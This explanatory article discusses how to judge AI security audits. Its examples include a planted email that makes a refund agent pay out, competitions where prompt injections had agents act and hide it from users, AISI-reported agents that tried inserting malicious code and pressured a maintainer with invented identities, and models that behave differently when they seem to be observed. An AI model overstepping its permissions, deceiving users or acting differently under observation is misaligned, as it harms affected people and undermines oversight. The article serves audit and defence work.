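# How to judge whether a security audit of an AI system has succeeded

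## What a security audit of an AI system is asked to show

A security audit of an AI system is an authorised examination, within a stated scope, of whether anyone can make the system break its security rules, or whether the system breaks them on its own. The practice borrows from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission, and from assurance engagements, in which an accountant or similar practitioner checks someone's statement against fixed criteria. AI auditors have no agreed rules for this work yet. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of the most capable models involves, even as AI companies were proposing to rely more on outside auditors. It is therefore unclear which results show that such an audit succeeded.

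### The system under audit

In an invented example, a retailer runs an office agent, an AI model connected to tools that let it act. The agent reads the customer-service inbox, looks up orders and issues refunds through a payment service. The retailer's rules allow refunds only to the card used for the order, and a supervisor must approve any refund above €200. An unauthorised action is one that the system's owner or user has not permitted, whoever or whatever caused it. In this example, it could be a refund to a stranger's card or a €900 refund that no supervisor approved.

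The agent's job is to read email from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The steps from the planted email to the missing money form an attack path, which runs through several components. The model interprets the email and proposes a refund. The tools and their credentials determine whether that refund can go through, since the agent's payment key may permit refunds of any size or only small ones. The surrounding software assembles the text that the model receives, carries its requests to the tools and keeps the logs. The supervisor is the last component. A weakness in one component may matter little if another compensates for it. For example, a model that many emails can mislead does limited damage if the payment service rejects every refund to an unfamiliar card.

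In *AI security testing*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents. OWASP also tells testers to examine the human approver, because false urgency or a long run of requests can wear down a normally careful reviewer.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the authorisation server, a separate program that issues permissions, has no permission for that recipient and attachment, which the firm's policy requires. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim. The refund agent could have the same gap. A supervisor's click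 on "OK" in a chat window is not the same as a permission that names the amount and the card and that the payment service checks before it releases money.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The error seems to be common. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. Their own scoping review began with 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that examine how the parts of a system work together. Security is among the qualities assessed in 12 of the 58 (20.7 per cent), compared with 69.0 per cent for technical performance.

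That figure does not describe AI audits in general, because the review excluded audits of a model alone. The reviewers ran their searches in November 2024, so they also missed more recent work on agents. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Still, the documents address whole systems, and most of them do not examine whether an attacker could misuse the system.

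### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether an audit succeeded may be asking whether the system is secure, whether the auditors did their work well, or whether anything changed as a result, and the answers can differ. Suppose the auditors plant an email that gets the refund agent to send €900 to the auditors' own card. The system has failed, but the audit has so far succeeded because the auditors found out what the retailer hired them to find out. If the retailer then leaves the agent running as before, nothing has changed. A hurried auditor might instead try a dozen outdated attacks, see no refund and issue a certificate. Even if the agent is secure, that certificate is not a good reason to think so.

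A good audit begins before any testing, with a claim specific enough to check. According to Zhao, an auditor can check a claim about an agent only when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our refund agent is safe" does not meet this standard, but "Every refund above €200 that the agent issued in March had a supervisor's prior permission for that amount and card" could. One authenticated exception is enough for the auditor to find a claim of this form "contradicted". To find it "supported", the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every refund in scope and that each refund conformed. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

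Zhao's method extends an earlier framework, *Auditable Agents* (2026). *Auditable Agents* requires a defensible verdict on a single action to include the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. OWASP adds that testers should decide in advance which layers they will test and how deeply, and should report anything left untested as a finding. (A finding is one weakness as an auditor reports it, whether or not anyone has shown that an attacker can exploit it.) If the retailer never gave the auditors access to the payment service, the report should say so.

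Many published audit methods fall short of what older industries expect. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor.

Auditors can point to several kinds of result as a sign of success. For the refund agent they would look like this:

- Finding count: the auditors report fourteen weaknesses. The total may mix serious flaws with ones that could never cost the retailer any money.
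- Verified attack path: the auditors demonstrate every step from a planted email to a refund, and a verifier confirms that the money moved. A verifier is a check separate from the auditor who claims success, such as the payment service's own ledger.
- Reproducible failure: a second team repeats the attack under the recorded conditions, and the refund goes out again in 14 of 50 runs. That share is the reproduction rate; the attack success rate is the share of all attack attempts that meet a stated definition of success.
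- Tested boundary: the auditors submit a forbidden refund directly to the payment service, without the model in between, and see whether the software refuses it.
- Clean result: the auditors carry out the planned attacks and no unauthorised refund occurs. They can measure how often their method finds a flaw by using it on a positive control, for instance a copy of the agent with a known weakness.
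- Confirmed fix: the retailer repairs the flaw, and the auditors run a retest with the original attack and close variants of it.
- Tested recovery: in a recovery test, the retailer revokes the agent's payment key and reverses the false refunds, then records the outcome and the time it took.

### Why AI systems complicate the judgement

A flaw in conventional software usually behaves the same way each time someone triggers it, but a language model can respond to the same email with a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. OWASP therefore advises testers to repeat their tests and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack works once in fifty runs on average, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work. Conversation length also matters, since a safeguard that holds in the first exchange may fail by the tenth.

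A model's behaviour may also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the change in behaviour is harder for an auditor to notice. A refund agent might treat an obvious tester differently from an ordinary customer, but the study did not test refund agents, and its small average effects do not show how large the problem would be for one.

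An attack can also fail only because the agent did not understand the task, which doesn't show that the agent is secure. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has a separate category for such cases, "safe by incompetence". If the refund agent loses track of a long email thread and does nothing, the test ends without a refund, but a more capable model might follow the thread to the end and issue one.

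Companies often replace models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. For the refund agent, the report would have to list the model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions. A new model would put in doubt every result about how the agent responds to email. A result about the payment service's own limit could still hold if nobody had altered the payment service.

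Those results differ because of where the rule is placed. The retailer might write "never refund more than €200 without approval" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software supplies to the model. The model processes that sentence together with all its other input, including the attacker's email, and if it requests a €900 refund anyway, nothing in the prompt can block the payment. A limit inside the payment service can block it, because the limit is an enforcement boundary, a point where software outside the model permits or denies an action. OWASP states that controls found only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection", and it recommends testing the checks on tool requests independently of the model. An auditor who tests only through the inbox may see the agent decline every large refund and still not know whether a boundary exists.

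### Herley's argument: tests show insecurity, never security

Some of the difficulty is not specific to AI. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) begins by noting that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure.

The owner of an AI system wants it to avoid bad outcomes indefinitely. However long the system has run without incident, a bad outcome may still happen later. An observer can therefore discover that a system fails this requirement, but can never confirm by observation that it meets it.

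To claim that a protective measure is sufficient for security is to claim that every system with the measure is secure. One successful attack on such a system refutes this. To claim that the measure is necessary is to claim that every secure system has it. Refuting this would require a secure system without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley reports that he had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, which does not disprove the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

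As a result, security advice tends to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. If the auditors tell the retailer that it is not secure without a second approver, for example, no later event could prove them wrong. A long list of such recommendations is therefore poor evidence of a good audit.

Herley considers some ways around this problem. An organisation can define security as meeting a list of stated goals, which an observer can check, but an attacker may use a route that the list doesn't cover. A formal proof also depends on assumptions about what the attacker can do. A claim becomes testable when it specifies a time interval, or the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For the refund agent, such a claim might be: "When these 500 planted emails reach the inbox, the payment service releases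 no refund above €200 without a matching permission." This claim could turn out to be false, so it is informative if it holds.

Clean results are still useful under this argument, because they can put an upper limit on how often the tested attacks are likely to work. The argument is also consistent with Zhao's verdict of "supported", which concerns a closed period and complete records. Such a verdict could establish that every large refund in March had the required permission, but not that the same will be true in April, when someone may attack the agent for the first time. A definition of success therefore cannot require auditors to establish that a system is secure, because no audit could then succeed. A definition that treats the absence of findings as proof of security would favour the auditors who search least.

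### Success as a system that later passes

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing as continuously estimating the risk that a deployed system violates a stated constraint. It defines an audit as successful if developers use the results in further development and the resulting model passes the audit or keeps the risk under control.

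This definition suits the retailer, which pays for an audit to get fewer false refunds and has little use for a report its engineers cannot act on. It also fits Herley's argument, since an observer can see whether a system meets a stated criterion.

An audit's verdict can depend heavily on the criterion, as one of the proposal's examples shows. COMPAS is a tool that American criminal courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and concluded that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. Its developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that analysts can reach conflicting verdicts from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion first. The refund agent could likewise pass a test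 that counts only refunds to strangers' cards and fail one that also counts missing approvals.

Even with a fixed criterion, a later pass can mislead. The retailer might block the exact emails that the auditors used and leave the underlying weakness in place. The agent would then pass the same audit, and the original audit would count as a success under the definition. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of a manipulated test, but their definition doesn't guard against such manipulation. A retest with new variants of the emails would help. The definition also doesn't make clear whether a careful audit has succeeded if the agent was sound from the start and the audit leads to no further development.

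An audit is hardest to judge when the system's owner ignores its findings. The auditors have shown that a planted email produces a €900 refund, the ledger confirms it, and a second team has repeated it, but the retailer does nothing. Under the proposed definition the audit did not succeed, although it answered its question correctly and nobody disputes the evidence. This seems wrong as a judgement of the auditors, who usually cannot compel a client to repair anything, but it is reasonable for the whole exercise, because customers are no safer than before. The definition combines the second question, what the auditors established, with the third, what the owner then did about it, and the two need separate answers. The auditors share the blame, however, if the retailer failed to act because their report left out the steps its engineers needed to reproduce the failure.

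## What a count of findings shows: attack competitions and the 2026 surge in reported flaws

A count of findings is the easiest audit result to publish, since it fits in a headline and seems to need no explanation. A large count may come from a thorough audit, from many people repeating one attack, or from an auditor who reports every suspicion without checking it.

### 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models

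Some of the largest counts for AI agents come from public competitions. Gray Swan AI, a company that organises attacks on AI models to test them, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and criteria for a successful attack. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. Automated judges ruled first on each attack, and human experts could review the ruling on appeal.

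Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. This is good evidence that none of them could withstand a large crowd of motivated attackers, but the total is weak evidence about any one model. The average was about 2,800 successful attacks per model, but some models resisted better than others, and Anthropic's Claude models resisted best. The paper warns that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because that model was added late.

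The prizes also gave participants a reason to reuse any attack that worked, because the organisers shared out $171,800 partly according to how many successes each participant had. One template, with only the harmful request replaced, worked on 58 per cent of the behaviours tested on one Google model, and on 50 and 45 per cent on two others. The total could therefore count a single weakness many times.

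Even the success rate depends on the denominator. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4 per cent. The paper probably divides by user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts.

Gray Swan has since run further competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants attacked 13 models with prompt injections in emails, web pages and code files. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. The paper calculates success rates per attempt, and these ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

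The fall from 62,000 successful attacks to 8,648 is not clear evidence of progress, because the later competition had fewer participants, different models and a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and also met the conditions for the reply in about half of those cases. Counting every harmful action would have nearly doubled the model's recorded failures.

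For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. If participants had attacked Claude Opus 4.5 twice as often, they would probably have recorded about twice as many successes, although the model would have been no less secure. The organisers removed repeats only when the text, model and scenario were all identical. One participant's 63 near-identical versions of a single attack, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, therefore count as 63 successes.

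Dziemian and colleagues also count the scenarios in which a model failed at least once, so repeating a successful attack in the same scenario does not raise the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. This count still rises with effort, but an owner can use it to see how widely a model fails. Neither count applies directly to a working product, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. For this reason, the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

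According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026, followed by a three-week bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for the flaws they report) on agent software in production use. An agent's owner who uses the same software should find the bounty's results more useful than results from simulated tools.

### 10 runs, 19 actions and two models

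The problem of what to count also arose in a much smaller exercise at AISI. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 states that in 10 of these runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it.

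AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The number of findings could therefore be 19, 10 or two, depending on whether we count actions, runs or models. It could also be fewer than 10, because AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

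The right unit to count depends on what the reader needs to know. AISI needed the list of actions because it had to contact the people affected. Someone who wants to know how often a model behaves this way needs the number of runs with and without the behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent). The combined figure of 10 in 122 (about 8 per cent) does not show this difference.

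These rates are also uncertain for reasons besides the small numbers. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so an unsanctioned action in one run could make one in a later run more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

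The retailer with the refund agent could face the same ambiguity. Its auditors might report fourteen weaknesses that are fourteen different emails, all of which work because the payment service has no limit on refunds. An engineer could fix all fourteen with one change. Another report might contain a single finding, that the agent's payment key also opens the customer database, and fixing that could take months.

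### From suspected flaw to fix

The largest counts of 2026 came from companies that used AI models to search ordinary software (browsers, operating systems and web shops) for security flaws. Because AI was the auditor rather than the system under audit, these counts do not measure how secure AI systems are. They are useful because some of the companies published how many findings remained after each later check, and findings about AI agents have to pass the same checks. Someone has to confirm that a finding is real and not a duplicate, and the system's owner has to accept it and fix the flaw. Findings about agents are probably harder to confirm, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

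Anthropic used its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected organisations, to search open-source software. This is software whose code anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers often maintain it. On 2 November 2026 the public dashboard on which Anthropic tracks these findings showed the following totals:

| Stage | Findings | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
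| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude found a crash or suspected a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm examined the candidate |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainers received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix |

The first total is sixty times the last. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that appear serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and the remaining 31,590 may contain a larger share of false alarms. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. Nobody can therefore calculate from these totals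 what share of the confirmed flaws has been repaired.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that "confirmed" findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code. An earlier update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical and that people had since assessed. Of these, 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic used that rate to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws among all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. This projection assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

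Removing duplicates can lower a published total without making the software any safer. Three totals on the dashboard, including the number of reports to maintainers, were lower in November 2026 than in October because Anthropic had stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking readers to trust it. Anthropic explained the low count by saying that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The share of reports with a known patch has since risen from about 6 per cent in May, when eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds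 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, to about 12 per cent in November. The later removal of duplicates makes the comparison inexact, but the great majority of reported flaws still had no known fix.

The dashboard partly answers Schneier's complaint about secrecy. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later releases those details, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that they have not been changed, but the fingerprint cannot show that an unreleased finding is real.

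Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it could directly repair the code it searched. Its well-known total of 271 counts flaws that it found with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150, which makes it a much stronger figure than a count of candidates. Outsiders still arrived at other numbers, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains why. Mozilla grouped the flaws its own staff had found into three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Those entries cover 316 flaws rather than 271 because they include some that Mozilla found by other means. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, 41 of which outsiders had reported.

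Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as certain memory errors, so the rating does not mean that anyone has shown how to take over a user's browser with the flaw. Mozilla generally does not build working attacks, because its engineers can make better use of the time by finding and fixing more flaws. One such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, which has several layers of protection. Rating flaws this way makes sense for a company that will fix them anyway, but a client who has to decide which of fourteen findings to fix first may need more evidence.

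Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports that its discovery tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. That total counts the tool's output, not confirmed flaws. In one investigation into code stolen from a company, the tool found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, and Mandiant calls these true positives. To judge how reliable the tool was, a reader would also need the number of false alarms from those two days.

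GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, has a far higher fix rate than Anthropic, at 95 per cent according to GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. The team's AI agents suggest flaws, but a person validates every report before it goes out, and the team generally leaves out less serious flaws. Each report contains a working demonstration, and the researchers help the maintainers write and test the fix. The team also works on a much smaller scale. By March 2026 it had reported just over 80 flaws from this work, according to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*. The gap between GitHub's 95 per cent and Anthropic's 12 per cent thus reflects what each organisation chose to send, how much help it gave and how long the maintainers had had to respond, not which AI model finds flaws better.

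### The cost of false alarms

Mozilla describes an asymmetry in unchecked findings. Anyone can easily ask a language model to find a "problem" in some code, but a maintainer needs time and skill to establish that the problem does not exist. According to slides from GitHub, by mid-2025 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, classed about 20 per cent of the reports they received as worthless AI output and only about 5 per cent as legitimate. At that rate, they had to read about twenty reports to find one real flaw, which would take ten hours if each report took half an hour.

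Accurate reports can also overwhelm their recipients. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Once maintainers are at capacity, a higher count of findings no longer leads to more repairs, and it may delay important repairs if maintainers have to search for the serious flaws among the rest.

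An auditor is usually better placed than the client to check whether findings are real. Stöckli says that GitHub tries to take on the work that false positives create. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, recommends having one AI model look for flaws and a different one validate them, to reduce thousands of raw candidates to a short list. A retailer that pays its auditors by the finding would give them a reason to split one weakness into several entries and to leave the doubtful ones for the retailer's engineers. An auditor who delivers three confirmed findings may have done better work than one who delivers fourteen unconfirmed ones.

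### What a count can show

Counts are useful for comparison if the scope and method stay the same. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers under the same rules, and the order of the models changed little as attempts accumulated. The differences between models therefore probably reflect the models themselves. Rounds are harder to compare because the organisers plan new scenarios and newer models for each one, so a lower success rate may only mean that the new scenarios were more difficult.

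Running the same set of attacks against each model avoids this problem. The organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition. These attacks worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45 per cent of cases and against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 16 per cent. This suggests a real improvement, although the comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody had yet had the chance to adapt them to Gemini 3 Pro.

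A count of findings can rise sharply when the search method changes, as Mozilla's did in 2026. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security flaws a month during 2025, between 60 and 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April, though Firefox had not suddenly become many times less secure. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla announcement that attributes 22 fixes in Firefox 148 to work with an earlier Claude model, compared with the 271 in Firefox 150. Between those releases, Mozilla obtained a stronger model and built its own software to direct the search and test the results. The increase shows that the new method finds more, but not how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the software around it. If Mozilla now kept both unchanged and the monthly count fell, that would be some evidence that the flaws this method can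 find were running out.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". To know how close they are, defenders need an estimate of the total, which sometimes can be made from two independent counts but not from one. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

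For an audit, two teams examine the same system separately. The first team reports n1 flaws, the second reports n2, and m flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is then

N ≈ n1·n2/m

If the first team finds 20 flaws in the refund agent, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first team has found two-thirds of what the second team found. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team has also found about two-thirds of the total, which is therefore about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain.

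The weak point is the assumption of a fair sample. Auditors tend to find the same easy flaws because they learn from the same guides and use similar tools. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and dividing by a larger m makes the estimate smaller. Suppose the refund agent has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard. If the first team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one, it will find on average 16 easy and 4 hard flaws, or 20 in all. If the second team's chances are 60 and 7.5 per cent, it will find on average 12 easy and 3 hard flaws, or 15 in all. The two lists would share about 10 flaws, nearly all of them easy. These figures match those in the first calculation, so the formula would again give about 30, half the true number. If all 60 flaws were equally easy to find, lists of this length would share only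 about five.

An estimate from auditors with similar habits is therefore better read as a minimum. But if one team concentrates on the inbox and the other on the payment service, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. The teams also need to count flaws the same way, because someone has to decide which findings match. If two of the ten shared findings are judged to be different flaws, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5.

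AI auditors make it easy to search the same code twice, but the two searches may share too few findings for a useful estimate. GitHub advises users of its tool to run it more than once on the same code, preferably with different models, because a second run sometimes produces entirely different results. If the runs share no findings, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. When both lists contain only confirmed flaws within the same scope, the lack of overlap is a reason to keep searching, however long either list is.

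## A verified path to an unauthorised action: the AgentXploit benchmark

Demonstrating a whole attack path that a separate verifier accepts is much harder than reporting a suspicion, and auditors can fail at it even when the flaw is real. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They built an automated system that audits AI agents and tested it on 72 flaws that other people had already published.

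### Three roles with different powers

AgentXploit divides the work between two AI agents and a checking program. The first agent, the analyser, reads the target's source code, configuration and documentation. It looks for places where outside material enters the system, such as a web request or an uploaded file, and for sensitive operations, such as changing a file or running a command. It then tries to trace paths from these entry points to the sensitive operations. Because the search can be long, the analyser keeps its evidence in a report outside the model's working memory. It then produces a list of candidate attack paths.

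The second agent, the exploiter, takes that list and attacks a running copy of the target. It may also read the code, but it can act only through the interface a real attacker would have, such as a chat window or a document the target later retrieves. Changing the target's protected files directly does not count. After a failed attempt, the exploiter sees the target's response and a permitted part of its execution log, and revises the attack.

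The verifier is an ordinary program that runs outside both agents, and only it can mark an attempt as successful. Depending on the flaw, it looks for evidence of the unauthorised action in a protected file, a database, an outgoing connection or elsewhere. The exploit must also match a path that the analyser reported for the same case. Without that rule, the system could get credit for describing a difficult flaw and then exploiting an easier one in the same code.

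Human auditors could divide the refund audit in the same way. One auditor reads the retailer's code and suspects that text in an email can determine which card receives the refund. Another sends emails to a test copy of the agent. The payment service's ledger, which neither can edit, shows whether the money moved.

### What source code can establish

The analyser has access to far more information than an outside attacker normally would. Liang and colleagues designed the system for audits before release, in which the developer's staff or a contractor can read everything. This access helps discovery because the connections between components are often invisible from outside. Without reading the code, for example, a customer who writes to the refund agent cannot tell whether the software also passes attachments to the model.

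A path that looks complete in the code may still fail in the running system. The model may ignore the planted text, or a permission setting elsewhere may block the last step. The forum post *We cannot simulate AI security research* discusses a tool that identified hundreds of vulnerabilities in automated workflows on GitHub by analysing their files, without attacking real projects. The post argues that attacks on most of them would probably fail in practice. It also criticises a more striking result that depended on unusually broad permissions. With GitHub's default access key, which works for only one project, the same attack would have exposed much less. A working exploit is therefore good evidence about a deployed agent only if the test copy has the same permissions.

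*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many flaws suspected from code survive further tests. Its system scanned 50 widely used open-source projects and found 17,574 places that matched a known vulnerability pattern. For 1,212 of these, it produced a test that triggered the flaw in isolation. For 510, about 3 per cent of the original matches, it demonstrated that an attacker could gain a new capability against a running system, such as reading a file or bypassing a login. In the operating system FreeBSD, it could trigger 180 flaws but produced only three such demonstrations.

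The other 97 per cent are not all false alarms. Shakevsky and colleagues tuned their search to miss as little as possible, accepting that it would return many doubtful matches. They also point out that a failed demonstration shows only that one attempt did not work.

### 72 known flaws in 12 agent systems

Liang and colleagues collected their cases from public vulnerability records and security reports from 2023 to 2025. A language model narrowed the list, and people then checked each remaining case against the code and a running copy. They kept a case only if it met three criteria:

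- The flaw allowed a concrete harm, such as data theft or unauthorised access to files.
- The vulnerable version could run without proprietary infrastructure.
- An external program could check for the harmful outcome and reach a definite answer.

Before admitting a case, the researchers also confirmed that a known exploit worked against it. Each case is in effect a positive control, so if an audit fails on it, the reason cannot be that the flaw was unexploitable.

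The criteria also limit what the benchmark can measure by excluding commercial agents that outsiders cannot run and harms that a program cannot easily recognise, such as when a supervisor gradually stops reading the refund requests he approves.

In 59 of the cases the path is direct, meaning the attacker can reach the entry point himself, for instance by sending the agent a message. The other 13 paths are indirect and begin in material the agent later reads, such as a retrieved document or a tool's response. The planted email to the refund agent would be an indirect path. Either kind may depend on misleading the model or on a conventional flaw in the surrounding software.

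### Finding the path is harder than using it

The researchers tested the two stages separately and then together. In the first test, the analyser had to find the known path from the code alone. In the second, they described the flaw to the exploiter, which only had to exploit it. In the end-to-end test, the system received the code and a running copy but no description of the flaw. For comparison, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attempted the end-to-end task on its own. Both systems used the model gpt-5.1-codex.

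| Test | Direct paths (59) | Indirect paths (13) | All cases (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the path in the code | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 59.0 ± 7.7 | 71.8 ± 3.2 |
| Exploiting a flaw already described | 91.5 ± 1.7 | 71.8 ± 4.4 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| AgentXploit, end to end | 59.3 ± 2.9 | 59.0 ± 8.9 | 59.3 ± 2.1 |
| Codex, default budget | 40.7 ± 3.4 | 28.2 ± 7.7 | 38.4 ± 2.9 |
| Codex, matched token budget | 48.0 ± 2.0 | 38.5 ± 4.4 | 46.3 ± 1.6 |

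The figures are percentages of cases, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs. The standard deviation shows how much a system's results varied when it repeated the same cases, and does not indicate how it would perform on other flaws.

AgentXploit outperformed Codex partly because it used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), about 108,000 per case compared with 29,500 for Codex at its default setting. The researchers then raised Codex's token limit to match AgentXploit's and told it to keep searching until it succeeded or reached the limit. This narrowed the gap from 21 percentage points to 13, although Codex still used only 76,000 tokens on average.

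Liang and colleagues do not attribute the remaining gap solely to the handover between analyser and exploiter, because the systems also differed in their instructions, tool use and memory management. The same verifier judged both systems, so the comparison does not measure the value of an independent verifier.

In the first end-to-end run, AgentXploit failed on 29 of the 72 cases. In 20, the analyser never reported the right path. In the other nine it did, but the exploiter could not make the attack work. All five failures on indirect paths were the analyser's, typically because it did not connect an outside input to the operation that input could influence. An auditor who only tries many attacks at an entry point chosen in advance would avoid this difficulty, but would never discover a path that starts somewhere else.

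Average success rates conceal large differences between projects. GPT_Academic, an open-source tool for academic work, accounts for 22 of the 72 cases. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 19 of these but only 24 of the other 50, while Codex succeeded on 14 of the 22 and 14 of the 50. For an unfamiliar agent, it is therefore more realistic to expect AgentXploit to succeed about half the time than 59 per cent of the time. The evidence on indirect paths is weaker still, because there are only 13 cases and each one changes the success rate by 7.7 percentage points.

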